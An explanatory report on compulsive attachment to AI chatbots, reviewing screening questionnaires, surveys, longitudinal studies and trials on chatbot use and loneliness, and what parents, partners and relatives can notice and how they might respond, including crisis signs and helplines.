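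A school would do better to question only pupils about whom it already has some concern. If 15% of pupils who have started missing lessons have the problem, a positive result from the same questionnaire would be right 60% of the time in that group. Staff would also have far fewer conversations to hold, and a reason for each one besides the score.

The figure for the clinic is probably too optimistic. It assumes that specificity stays at 90%, but many patients without compulsive attachment will be depressed or anxious, and may therefore agree with statements about escape, discomfort and lost interest. If specificity fell to 75%, the positive predictive value would fall from 78% to 59%. The gaming scale seems to have given more false alarms in clinics than among students, so some drop in specificity is likely.

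### What to conclude from a high score

A mother whose daughter scores highly on one of these scales can conclude that her daughter agrees with many of its statements. That is a good reason to ask her about them, but not to tell her she is addicted or take her phone. The mother was presumably already worried, which makes a real problem more likely than it would be for a random pupil, but nobody can say by how much.

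A mother reading her daughter's questionnaire should look at the individual answers before the total. If her daughter agrees that she uses a chatbot every day, prefers it for looking things up and would find life awkward without it, she may just be describing a useful tool. If she agrees that she has tried to cut down and failed, or that she is losing sleep or friends, those answers deserve attention even when the total is low. Asking her about the last time she tried to stop is a better next step than giving her a second questionnaire. Repeating the same questionnaire a week later adds little, because someone who misunderstood a statement, or who calls every enthusiasm an addiction, will probably do so again.

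A clinician can use the answers in the same way, to start a conversation. To look for compulsive attachment, they could ask the six relationship questions from the LLM-D12, then ask about failed attempts to cut back, and then about sleep, work, study and relationships. Together these questions would cover the bond, the loss of control and the harm, which none of the six scales does well by itself. Nobody has tested this combination, so adding up the answers would be a mistake. A clinician who writes a score in a patient's notes should also record the scale's name and version and that it has no clinical cut-off, because a colleague may otherwise read "scored 44" as a diagnosis.

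Low scores also need careful interpretation. In the school example, more than 99% of the pupils who screen negative do not have the problem, but 98% of all the pupils do not have it, so a negative result adds very little information. People can also hide a problem more easily from a questionnaire than from someone who lives with them. A teenager who expects to lose his companion app if he answers honestly has a strong reason to tick "never". If he does, but is also falling asleep in lessons after talking to the app until four in the morning, his parents should give the sleepiness more weight than his answers.

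## Whether chatbot use causes withdrawal or follows from it

A questionnaire that someone fills in only once can't show whether chatbot use or social withdrawal came first. Social withdrawal means seeing less of people and dropping old activities, and is different from the withdrawal symptoms that some users feel without their chatbot. Suppose a man who used to play football with friends every Thursday now spends his Thursdays with a companion app. His wife thinks the app drew him away from his friends, but his brother thinks he fell out with them in the spring and found the app afterwards.

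### What each view predicts

The I-PACE model of addiction starts with a person's existing troubles, attachment theory starts with someone who is upset and wants comfort, and sceptics think the existing trouble explains most of what follows. All three views therefore predict that lonely or distressed people will turn to chatbots more, so evidence that they do cannot show which view is right.

The three explanations differ on what happens next. If the man is addicted, he is likely to keep chatting on Thursdays even after his friends have made up with him, and to lose more of his old life as he loses control over his use. If he is attached, the app now does what his friends used to do for him, so the harm should depend more on whether he confides in it instead of them than on how long he talks. If his use is a symptom, it should rise and fall with his loneliness and add little to it, although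 compensatory use theory allows for the use to cause some further problems.

The most useful question for researchers is therefore whether chatbot use predicts later withdrawal among people who were equally lonely at the start.

### Studies that question people once

Most studies are cross-sectional, meaning they survey each person only once. They can show that chatbot use and unhappiness occur together, but not which came first.

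Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI (*Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026). Only 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51% described their relationship with the chatbot in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Those who used it mainly for companionship scored lower on a measure of well-being that combined life satisfaction, mood, loneliness, support and belonging. The gap was about as large as the one between single people and people with a partner.

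In the same survey, people who used the app more intensively had higher well-being. This is weak evidence against worries about heavy use, because only one of the seven questions in the intensity score is about daily time. Others cover how many chatbots people would confide in, whether they are proud to tell others about them, and whether they would be sorry to lose them. Someone who talks proudly about a hobby is probably doing fairly well already. In an analysis based on conversations that 237 participants shared, intensity had no clear link with well-being.

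Among people who came mainly for companionship, those who used the app intensively or told it a lot about themselves were worse off still. The researchers offer two explanations. Relying on the app may build a habit of turning to it instead of people, or unhappy people may both seek company from it and use it more. The shared conversations partly support the second explanation. Of the conversations in which people revealed the most, 61% involved emotional distress and 18% suicidal thoughts. Some people described childhood trauma. Those troubles almost certainly began long before they used a chatbot, though using it may have made them better or worse since.

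People with few close contacts were also more likely to use Character.AI for companionship, as all three views predict. But the number of contacts, together with age, gender, relationship status and time on the app, explained only about 3% of the variation in who did so. The number of close contacts someone has is therefore a poor guide to whether they use a chatbot for company.

The largest study of this kind is *Affective Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Youth Mental Health* (Bonnesen, Krygsman and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 39,761 pupils in grades 4 to 12 in Ontario, Canada. According to the University of Ottawa's *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress*, 21% had asked a chatbot for help with their feelings or advice about relationships. By the researchers' threshold, 57.7% of these pupils had serious emotional problems, compared with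 29.2% of the others.

Serious problems were therefore about twice as common among pupils who sought emotional support from AI. After the researchers adjusted for loneliness, the sense of mattering to others, demographic differences and use of AI for schoolwork, the problems were only 26% more common. This smaller difference is hard to interpret. The researchers were right to adjust for loneliness if it had driven pupils to chatbots, but if chatbots had made pupils lonelier, the adjustment also removed part of the harm from the estimate.

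Medical Dialogues' *Seeking emotional support from generative AI may signal psychological distress in kids* reports that pupils who used AI more for schoolwork also had somewhat more emotional problems. Help with schoolwork is unlikely to replace a friend, so part of the link between emotional problems and seeking emotional support from AI may reflect which pupils use AI a lot.

The two percentages imply that about two-thirds of the pupils with serious emotional problems had never asked AI for emotional support, so a child who doesn't confide in a chatbot may still need help.

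Gallup's finding that young people who use AI as a friend are lonelier has the same limitation. Some other groups show the opposite association. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* found that people in Guangzhou, China, who used AI for company were less lonely than those who did not, especially if they had few human connections. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large Japanese study in which companion users had higher well-being, and the association was strongest among the loneliest people. Perhaps chatbots help some groups and harm others, or perhaps different kinds of people start using them in different places. Cross-sectional studies can't show which explanation is correct.

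### Studies that follow people over time

Researchers can learn more about which comes first by surveying the same people more than once. They check whether people who used chatbots more at the first survey are lonelier at the second than people who used them less but were equally lonely at the start. They also check whether lonelier people go on to use chatbots more.

In a 2024 study of Chinese adolescents by Huang and colleagues, anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health later. This supports sceptics who doubt that dependence on AI harms mental health. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, the review that reports these findings, calls such evidence about adolescents "especially limited".

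In this study, mentioned earlier, the share of pupils classed as dependent rose from 17% to 24% within a semester. Some of that increase may only mean that more pupils had begun using AI regularly.

This study has other limitations. A semester may be too short for someone to lose their friends. The researchers also studied dependence on AI in general, so a pupil who relied on it for essays could count as just as dependent as one with a virtual boyfriend. And the pupils answered before companion apps were as common as they are now.

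A study with a wider range of ages and a longer period produced a result less favourable to the sceptics. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys. At any one time, between 26% and 30% used chatbots for social purposes, which included asking for advice on life decisions as well as seeking company.

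People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and those who increased their use tended to feel more isolated at the following survey. This pattern would fit a lonely person turning to a chatbot, feeling better for an evening, and gradually ceasing to call friends.

However, Folk and Dunn measured emotional isolation with a single question. When they used a broader measure of social connection, less connected people still went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use no longer predicted a loss of connection. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests that social connection is part of a person's stable self-image, so a year of chatbot use would be unlikely to change it much. That is plausible, but the isolation result could also be due to chance, since it was one positive result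 out of two and a single question gives noisier answers than a longer questionnaire. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and ask readers not to draw strong conclusions.

Hedrih reports that people who had been through a break-up tended to feel less connected four months later, but didn't increase their social use of chatbots. Other major events, such as moving house, didn't lead to more use either. This suggests that people may not use chatbots mainly to cope with a crisis. The kind of loneliness that drives people to chatbots may develop more gradually, and a relative may find its start harder to date than a break-up.

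*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the study closest to compulsive attachment, surveyed 1,182 users of the companion app Character.AI and reached 439 of them again after about a year. Those who had used the app more intensively at the start tended to use it more for company and tell it more about themselves a year later. This fits the prediction of both the addiction and attachment views that use builds on itself. But 108 of the 439, about a quarter, had stopped using the app.

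The paper's subtitle says that sustained AI companionship "predicts" lower well-being through less contact with people. This makes the order of events sound clearer than it is. The researchers estimated two steps:

1. People who were one standard deviation higher in intensity of use at the second survey spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person. (A standard deviation is a measure of how widely people's scores typically spread around the average.)
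2. People who spent one standard deviation more time with others had well-being about 0.14 standard deviations higher, after adjusting for their well-being a year earlier.

Multiplying the two gives the part of the link that runs through contact with people, about 0.02 standard deviations. Even if all of it is causal, the average user would hardly notice it, though a few people could still have lost a great deal.

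The link between chatbot use and in-person contact may not be causal, because the researchers asked about in-person contact only at the second survey. The man who gave up football would look the same in these data whether he left his friends for the app or started using it after they dropped him. Chatbot use at the first survey had no significant direct link with well-being a year later. The researchers also did not test whether low well-being predicted later chatbot use, so they could not have found that the unhappiness came first.

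Dropout adds some doubt, because the participants who returned had been unhappier and had used chatbots less intensively than those who dropped out. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but no correction can fully recover the missing answers.

The table compares the results on the two questions.

| Study and measure | Do lonely or distressed people use chatbots more later? | Are heavier users worse off later? |
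|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, anxiety and depression | Yes | No |
| Folk and Dunn, emotional isolation | Yes | Yes |
| Folk and Dunn, social connection | Yes | No clear link |
| Zhang and colleagues, well-being | Not tested | Only if use continued, and the order is unclear |

The results in the first column are consistent, so distress probably leads to more chatbot use, but those in the second are mixed. Unlike the single surveys, these studies can account for how people felt at the start, but they can't rule out that some other change during the study affected both withdrawal and chatbot use. Someone who moves to night shifts in June may see less of her friends and talk more to a chatbot by October, without either causing the other.

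### What the trials tested

A trial can rule out such hidden causes by assigning people to groups at random. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial of chatbot use, from MIT and OpenAI. The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks by typing, speaking to a neutral voice or speaking to an engaging one. They also assigned people to have personal conversations, non-personal ones or whatever conversations they liked.

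In one experiment, researchers measured loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. None of the assigned conditions made a significant difference to any of the four, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. Those who trusted the chatbot more and felt more drawn to it as company were also more likely to be dependent on it.

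Voice and subject may still have some effect, even though the trial found no significant difference. If the 981 participants were split equally among the three modes, each mode had about 327. A simple calculation suggests that a trial of this size would probably detect a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between two modes, but could easily miss a smaller one. The result does make large effects unlikely, at least over a month of fairly light use (over 300,000 messages in total, or roughly eleven per person per day).

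The finding about heavy users, which newspapers and worried parents are most likely to quote, does not rest on random assignment. The researchers assigned how each person would talk to the chatbot but let people decide how much. This made sense for a study of chatbot design, because a company can choose a voice for its product. It would also be hard to make people chat for three hours a night, and those who did so because they were told to would not be using the chatbot compulsively.

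As a result, the trial can't show that longer use made people lonelier. Suppose one participant's husband left her in the second week. She would spend more of her empty evenings talking to the chatbot and finish the month lonelier, even if the chatbot had done her no harm. Adjusting for her loneliness on the first day would not help, because she wasn't lonely then. The trial doesn't show that long use is harmless either.

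The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so even a perfect comparison between text and voice could not show whether people would have been better off with neither. Four of the paper's eleven authors worked at OpenAI, as the first version by Fang and colleagues shows, but the finding about heavy users is unfavourable to the company.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) addressed the second gap. One group talked to a companion chatbot over three weeks while the other played word games. The chatbot had no overall effect on people's loneliness, social health or relationships. De Freitas reports that four weeks after the study, the researchers found that the word games had been more habit-forming than the companion.

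This result counts against the idea that a companion chatbot will hook almost anyone who tries it. It is weaker evidence about the few who do become compulsively attached, because the researchers gave the chatbot to people who had not gone looking for one. Among those given the chatbot, people who most wanted social connection came to see it as more humanlike, and those who saw it as more humanlike reported that it had a greater effect on how they dealt with other people. Those people might be the ones to watch, but the researchers could not assign anyone to see a chatbot as humanlike, so this part of the result has the same weakness as the finding about heavy users.

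Other trials help to explain how a chatbot could comfort someone and still leave them lonelier than they might have been. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. But Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) found a difference when they compared the two over two weeks in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*. Some students texted every day with Sam, a chatbot the researchers had designed to be consistently supportive, while others texted with a randomly chosen first-year student or wrote a short journal entry. Loneliness fell most among those who texted with another student, and Sam did no better than the journal.

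Nobody in that trial had to give up a friend to talk to Sam. But the result suggests that a student who spends an hour with a chatbot instead of texting a classmate loses something, even though the chatbot itself does her no harm. If she would otherwise have spent the hour alone, she loses little. This supports the attachment researchers' concern with substitution and may explain why the same app could be good for a housebound pensioner and bad for a teenager with friends.

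The most direct way to test how the amount of use affects people is to reduce it. The paper by Zhao, Wang and colleagues, cited earlier for its figures on ChatGPT, did this, and its main finding is its title, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. This is evidence that using AI can reduce contact with other people. The finding may not apply to someone with a strong bond to a chatbot, who could lose their only confidant when they stop, as the reactions to closed apps suggest.

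Chatbots can also help people talk to each other. In another experiment that the Association for Psychological Science describes, people thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with AI, and the other half used AI for something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. The man who gave up football could use his app to work out how to apologise to his friends.

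All these trials are short compared with the months or years over which a person might lose touch with friends. They also test use that researchers set up, whereas people in trouble usually choose their own chatbot and hours. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) similarly write in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* that much of the research on chatbots as treatment tests structured use, often under a research protocol, while many of the reported harms involve people using general-purpose chatbots on their own.

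### Hours, purpose or earlier loneliness

Hours of use are probably the weakest guide of the three when taken alone. Heavy users did worse in the trial by Fang and colleagues, but intensive users did better in the Character.AI survey, although that survey's score measured more than time. In the study of older adults in Guangzhou, companion users who were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot were lonelier, even after the researchers adjusted for how often they used AI.

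The purpose of the conversations is a better sign that someone is struggling. In the Character.AI survey, people who used chatbots for companionship had lower well-being, whether the researchers identified that use from people's stated reasons, their descriptions of the relationship or the conversations they shared. The Ontario pupils who asked chatbots for emotional support were also doing much worse than those who didn't. But two trials assigned the subject of conversation at random. Fang and colleagues found that the subject had no significant effect, and Kirk and colleagues, in the trial described earlier, found only a very small one. Personal conversations therefore seem to be a sign of trouble more often than a cause of it.

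Earlier loneliness or distress is the best of the three predictors of who will use chatbots more later, since it is the only one that has held up in more than one long-term study. Whether it also predicts harm is less clear. Lonely people can gain or lose more from a chatbot's company, and the Japanese study suggests that some do gain. Nobody has compared hours, purpose and loneliness in one long-term study of people who have lost control of their use, so this ranking could change.

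If a parent asks about only one thing, it should probably be what their child uses the chatbot for. Two girls might each spend an hour a night on Character.AI, one writing a pirate comedy with her friends and the other asking a character whether anyone would miss her. The second girl needs help even if she cuts down to ten minutes a night.

### What a relative can infer from the order of events

If the man stopped playing football in March and installed his app in May, the app did not make him stop, and his wife has good reason to ask what happened in March. But the app may still be the reason he hasn't gone back. Folk and Dunn's results suggest that loneliness could lead to chatbot use, which could then deepen the loneliness, so the first cause may not be the one that matters most now.

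If he installed the app in January and stopped playing in March, the app is more likely to have caused his withdrawal, but the dates don't prove it. Depression can develop for months before anyone else notices, and he may have installed the app for company because he already felt low. His wife would learn more by finding out why he installed it. An answer like "I couldn't face anyone" suggests he was already withdrawing, whereas "I was bored on the train" does not.

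Relatives can get the order of events wrong, because they usually know when they discovered the chatbot and not when the person began using it. For example, a man's wife can tell fairly exactly when he stopped playing football, because his boots stayed in the cupboard. But she may have noticed the app only in June, when he started using it at dinner, and concluded that he took it up after he stopped playing. He could check the date of his first conversation, if he is willing to.

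She can act without knowing whether the chatbot use or the withdrawal came first. Dunn's student trial suggests that regular contact with almost anyone may ease loneliness more than a chatbot does, though the students in it were not compulsively attached to one. If a friend invites the man back to football and he goes, then uses the chatbot less, he was probably lonely. If he declines so he can stay in with the app, it is now helping to keep him away from people, even if he withdrew before he started using it.

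## What families can see

The wife of the man who gave up football noticed his app only when he began using it at dinner. Nobody seems to have measured how often relatives notice compulsive attachment, or how early. Researchers have measured something similar for gaming by asking parents and children the same questions separately and comparing their answers.

### Questionnaires for parents of gamers

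*Assessing ICD-11 gaming disorder in adolescent gamers by parental ratings* (Paschke, Austermann and Thomasius, 2021) introduced the GADIS-P, which asks parents to rate nine statements about their child's gaming over the past 12 months. Four cover lost control and neglected duties, and five cover consequences such as lost friends or poor health. A tenth question asks how often the problems occurred. A child screens positive only if he or she scores above the cut-off on both groups of statements and the problems lasted for longer periods or occurred almost daily. A boy who games all weekend without such consequences would not screen positive.

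The parental version of the Internet Gaming Disorder Scale (PIGDS) uses yes-or-no questions that follow the nine DSM-5 criteria. The questions are adapted from a questionnaire for young people, with "you" changed to "your child". *Effect of an eight-week yoga program on adolescents with Internet Gaming Disorder* gives this example: has your child lost interest in hobbies because gaming is all she or he wanted to do?

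The Problematic Media Use Measure is for younger children and covers all screens. *Development and Validation of the Problematic Media Use Measure* reports its first test, with 291 mothers of children aged 4 to 11. The short form includes the statement "My child sneaks using screen media", according to *Adapting PCIT-Health for Telehealth Delivery*. It has no established cut-off, so a mother can learn that her son scores higher than other children but not whether he has a problem.

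The evidence for the GADIS-P is weaker than it looks. Paschke and colleagues tested it on 800 German parents, each with a child aged 10 to 17 who gamed at least weekly. Its two cut-offs caught 87% and 93% of the children whom the PIGDS identified, but the same parents filled in both questionnaires, and a parent who overreacts on one will probably do so on the other. GADIS-P scores correlated at 0.74 with PIGDS scores, 0.41 with the hours of gaming that the children reported, and only 0.15 with days absent from school or work. No clinician examined the children, which the researchers consider the study's most serious limitation.

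### How far parents and children agree

Three studies compared parents' answers with their children's. In the table, kappa measures how well parents and children agree on whether the child has a problem, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The first study is Wartberg, Zieglmeier and Kammerl (2019), *Accordance of Adolescent and Parental Ratings of Internet Gaming Disorder*, and the third is Tateno, Shimode and colleagues (2026), *Parent–child discrepancies in screening for Internet Gaming Disorder*.

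| Study | Parent–child pairs | Correlation between scores | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wartberg and colleagues | 985, interviewed face to face | 0.78 | about 0.6 |
| Paschke and colleagues | 800, child games at least weekly | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| Tateno and colleagues | 58, child attends a psychiatric clinic | 0.61 | 0.16 |

Parents and children broadly agree about which children have more symptoms, but much less about which ones exceed the cutoff. Parents in the German study rated 38 children above it. If about 3.7% of the children rated themselves above it, as in the researchers' earlier work, a kappa of 0.46 means that fewer than half of those 38 also rated themselves above the cutoff.

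In the Japanese clinics, 20 young people screened positive only on their parent's answers, and one only on their own answers. Parents and children gave similar estimates of weekday gaming, 3.8 and 4.0 hours respectively, but disagreed about whether it was doing any harm. A parent who repeats "you were on it for four hours" is therefore arguing a point the child already accepts.

There is some reason to believe the parents over the adolescents. Paschke and colleagues cite a study in which adolescents' own questionnaires missed 44% of the cases of disordered gaming that clinical interviews found. But families at a psychiatric clinic are already worried, and none of the three studies had a clinician judge whether the parent or the adolescent was right.

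Parents can also miss things. *Symptoms of Internet Gaming Disorder in Youth* did not include parent interviews, because young people with gaming problems often deceive their parents about how much they play, and because many symptoms, such as craving, are inner states. Parents are probably more likely to notice missed homework than craving.

### No such questionnaire exists for chatbots

The chatbot questionnaires that Vasiliu describes are for users to fill in about themselves, and nobody appears to have published a version for parents, partners or friends. Rewording the questions for a relative to answer would not always work. For example, *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* measured emotional dependence with four statements. A daughter could judge whether her mother finds it hard to stop talking to the AI, and perhaps whether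 her mother is unsettled when the app is down, but she could only guess whether her mother relies on the AI to calm herself.

Relatives would probably find it harder to recognise a problem with chatbots than with games, because someone confiding in a chatbot looks like they are texting a friend. A game fills the screen with movement, and the player often wears a headset and shouts.

### What young people keep to themselves

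Many parents do not know whether their child uses a chatbot. In a Pew Research Center survey, 64% of American teenagers said they used chatbots, while 51% of parents said their teenager did, according to CBS News' *Teens are using AI frequently in their daily lives*. Over a quarter of parents were unsure and 18% said no, according to *Survey shows parents underestimate their teenagers’ use of AI chatbots*. Eva Telzer, a psychologist quoted in WCCB Charlotte's *Teens say they are turning to AI for friendship*, said that parents "really have no idea this is happening". She was talking about friendship with chatbots, which is harder to see than chatbot use in general, for which her statement would be too strong. In Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), 12% of teenagers had asked a chatbot for emotional support or advice.

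The best figures on secrecy come from McBain, Cantor and colleagues' *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026), based on a November 2025 survey of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21. Of those surveyed, 19.2% had asked a chatbot for advice about their mental health, and 63.3% of that group had told nobody. AJMC's *AI Chatbot Use for Mental Health Advice Rises Sharply Among US Youth* (2026) reports that 28.0% had told friends and 16.4% a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or doctor. It is unclear whether those percentages refer to everyone who asked for advice, in which case about one in six told a trusted adult, or only to those who told someone, in which case about one in sixteen did.

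So many people kept quiet about asking a chatbot for advice that secrecy cannot be much of a warning sign. Only 5.8% of those who sought advice did so daily or nearly so, so most of the people who kept quiet were hiding occasional use, which 91.7% of them had found helpful. Some may have told a doctor about the problem itself, since people who had talked to a doctor about their mental health in the past six months were more likely to have asked a chatbot too.

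A much larger English survey supports this. Dolan (2026), in *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support*, reports that 2.7% of more than 24,000 secondary school students used chatbots this way. Nearly all of them were also getting help from friends, family or professionals, though about two-thirds still wanted more support. The American figure of 19.2% is about seven times as high, which is too large a difference to be chance. The American sample was older, and "advice" may have been easier to admit to than "support", but neither obviously explains a gap of that size.

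Younger children also keep some of their reasons for using chatbots from adults. Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina, surveyed more than 2,000 middle schoolers in one American state. According to SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026), he told NPR in October 2026 that more than half used chatbots, and that roughly two to four children in every classroom would rather interact with an AI than with another child. He said they used chatbots "for reasons they would not share with their parents and teachers." This preference doesn't by itself show compulsive attachment, and it may not last. An eleven-year-old who has just fallen out with her best friend might give a different answer a week later.

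### What parents notice, and what they misread

*What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026) compared 139 posts from parenting forums on Reddit with 1,489 from teenagers' forums, all about young people's use of AI for companionship. The researchers used a language model to sort the posts, after checking its sorting against that of human coders.

| Topic | Parents' posts | Teenagers' posts |
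|---|---|---|
| Sexual or age-inappropriate content as a risk | 47% | 6% |
| Attachment and dependence as a risk | 16% | 19% |
| Emotional support as a benefit | 5% | 27% |

Berkane and colleagues attribute the pattern to what someone outside the conversation can notice. Hours of chatting every night have visible effects, such as a tired child, so parents worry about dependence nearly as often as teenagers do. Sexual messages stand out when a parent reads the log. When a girl vents about a quarrel, there are no visible effects and her messages look like any others, so parents miss it.

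The explanation is plausible, but the posts may also differ because parents write to strangers when something has shocked them. A father who finds his daughter complaining to a chatbot about her friend has little reason to post. The parents and teenagers were also unrelated, so nobody knows what these teenagers' own parents had seen. The numbers are small too, since 16% of 139 posts is about 22. The firmest result is that teenagers raised attachment and dependence more than any other risk. A parent who brings up the subject may find that the child has already thought about it.

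Sewell Setzer III died by suicide in 2024, aged 14, after what SmarterArticles describes as an intense relationship with chatbots on Character.AI. The case made many parents aware of the danger. His mother, Megan Garcia, filed a lawsuit, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in a federal court in Florida that October. It alleges that he grew withdrawn soon after he started using the app in 2023, spent more and more time alone in his bedroom and quit the school basketball team. His parents noticed changes, restricted his phone and took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. By Garcia's account, the family did not know how attached he was to one of the characters until after he died.

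No court has ruled on whether these allegations are true. The judge let most of the claims go ahead in May 2025, and in January 2026 the parties, including Google, told the court they had agreed to settle.

If the account is right, his parents saw the change and acted on it, as most advice recommends. Everything they saw also fits depression, bullying or a bad year at school. They didn't know what he was doing on the phone, and they couldn't have learned it from the hours or the closed door.

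### Which warning signs have evidence behind them

Guidance for parents tends to present all warning signs as equally reliable. Project Media, a Brigham Young University website about children and screens, lists four main indicators of problematic use: difficulty putting the device down, constant preoccupation, secrecy, and intense distress when a parent restricts access. The table sorts these signs and some others by what supports them, using studies from earlier sections where they apply.

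| Sign | What supports it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Lost sleep, falling marks, missed work | Students who said chatbots harmed their lives slept worse and felt lower | Something else may be causing both |
| Failed attempts to cut back | Gaming specialists rate lost control highly; many users describe it | Relatives may never hear of the attempts |
| Distress when access stops | Students with more of it were also more depressed | It may be grief, or plain anger at a parent |
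| Dropping people or hobbies | Mixed: a year-long study linked chatbot use to later isolation on one measure of two | The person may have dropped them first |
| Confiding in the chatbot and nobody else | Mostly expert opinion, based on attachment theory | The person may have a confidant the family doesn't know about |
| Comparing people unfavourably with the chatbot | Expert opinion | Many contented users say the same |
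| Constant preoccupation | Weak: pupils preoccupied with social media were hardly worse off | It is often enthusiasm |
| Secrecy | Weak: most young people who ask chatbots for mental health advice tell nobody | It is often embarrassment |

Two of Project Media's four indicators therefore rank lowest. Even the evidence for the highest-ranked signs comes from what users said about themselves or what specialists thought about gamers. No study has had relatives look for these signs in a chatbot user and a clinician then check whether they were right.

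Several signs together are more convincing than any single one. A fourteen-year-old boy who hides his screen is probably behaving normally for his age. If he has also stopped going to band practice and fallen asleep in two lessons this week, his parents have enough reason to talk to him, whatever the cause.

### Partners and older relatives

All the parent questionnaires assume an adult who can set rules for a child. A partner can't set rules but often sees more. A wife, for example, may know when her husband comes to bed, whether he still tells her about his day and what is on the card statement. His chatbot use also affects her, which can distort her view. She may see twenty minutes a night with a romantic chatbot as an addiction if she feels betrayed, or see no problem with three hours if she is glad of the quiet. It helps to separate a complaint such as "you are talking to it about us",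 which is a matter for the couple, from "you have tried to stop and can't", which may be a matter for a doctor.

Older people often live alone, so their relatives see the least. The widow's sister meets her on Sundays and would notice if she left the choir, but not if she stayed up until three in the morning talking to her Replika. The sister could ask what a normal evening looks like now, or phone at a time when the widow used to welcome a call. The use itself is no reason for alarm. It would be more worrying if the widow began turning down visits or seemed newly confused about what the program is. Such confusion is a reason to see a doctor soon.

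### How to ask

Many parents don't talk with their children about AI. About four in ten parents in the Pew survey had discussed chatbots with their teenager. KEYT, a Californian broadcaster, reports a study in which 61% of young people said their parents rarely or never talked to them about AI. *AI Social Companions and Youth*, a tip sheet from Children and Screens, mainly recommends conversation. It advises parents to talk often about why children use AI, let them describe their experiences without judgement, and mention their own. This is expert opinion and nobody has tested it, but talking takes little effort and is the only way to learn about use that leaves no trace.

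A mother might begin by mentioning her own use of AI, such as asking ChatGPT how to word a difficult email, and then ask her son what he uses it for. If he mentions a character, asking "what's she like?" will encourage him to say more than "how long have you been doing this?" Later, perhaps on another day, she can ask what he gets from it that he doesn't get elsewhere, whether he has ever tried to use it less, and how that went. If he says he tried and was back within a day, she has learned more than she would have by watching him for a month.

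Two natural ways to open the conversation tend to go wrong. One is warning him that chatbots give terrible advice, because most young people who ask for it think it helped. The other is telling him that the character isn't real. He almost certainly knows already, and hearing it again may only make him feel stupid for minding. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts relevant to teenagers and found that knowing the AI was artificial did not prevent guilt, obligation or grief.

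The same tip sheet tells parents to set device-free times and to consider prohibiting AI companions for children altogether. A parent who asks first can still prohibit them, but will know what the child would lose, which matters because sudden removal has its own risks.

### Controls, alerts and private messages

The parental controls that OpenAI and Character.AI introduced in 2025 did not let parents read their teenagers' conversations. ChatGPT's controls, introduced in September, let a parent who linked accounts with a teenager set quiet hours and switch off features such as voice and memory. OpenAI would also alert the parent if its systems and reviewers found signs of serious danger, such as self-harm. Character.AI's reports for parents, introduced earlier that year, showed how long a teenager spent on the app and with which characters.

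A time report can confirm that a child was awake at three in the morning, but not what he was talking about. It also covers only one service, and he may use several or open a second account. An alert is worth acting on at once, even though some will be false alarms, but a lack of alerts means very little. Namvarpour and colleagues cite research in which parents overestimated chatbots' safeguards, and Children and Screens tells parents not to rely on the controls.

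Reading the messages, which a worried parent will be tempted to do, may give poorer information than it seems to. Berkane and colleagues cite a study in which parents judged risk by single events, such as one flirtatious line, while experts looked for patterns over time. A mother reading her daughter's chats may be horrified by a violent pirate scene and overlook that her daughter wrote "nobody sat with me today" on forty evenings.

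Secretly reading a daughter's conversations with a chatbot can also do serious harm. Some of the messages are probably about her mother. If the daughter finds out, she may move to an app her mother has never heard of and stop answering questions, and her mother will then see less than before. Asking her to show a conversation of her own choosing is slower, but her mother can still ask again later. The balance is different with young children, whose parents can say from the start that they will look from time to time. An adult partner has a right to privacy, and searching their phone in secret may do more harm to the relationship than the chatbot has.

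Danger to life outweighs all this. A parent who believes a child may be suicidal should look, and explain afterwards.

### Signs that need help now

Relatives can wait for a good moment to talk about most of what they notice, but three things need a response right away, whether or not they are related to the chatbot.

Warning signs of suicide or self-harm include talking about it, saying goodbye, giving away treasured belongings, and telling a chatbot about a plan. Families should ask directly whether the person is thinking of killing themselves, because asking does not plant the idea. They should stay with the person, put medicines and any weapons out of reach, and call for help. People in the United States can call or text 988 at any hour, and NHS 111 in Britain has a mental health option. If the danger is immediate, families should call an ambulance.

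*Fixed false beliefs.* A man may be certain that a chatbot has chosen him for a mission, or is sending him signals through the television, and no evidence changes his mind. This is different from a widow saying with a smile that her Replika missed her, because she knows it is a program. Arguing with the man rarely helps. He needs to see a doctor the same day, and an emergency service if he seems likely to act on the belief.

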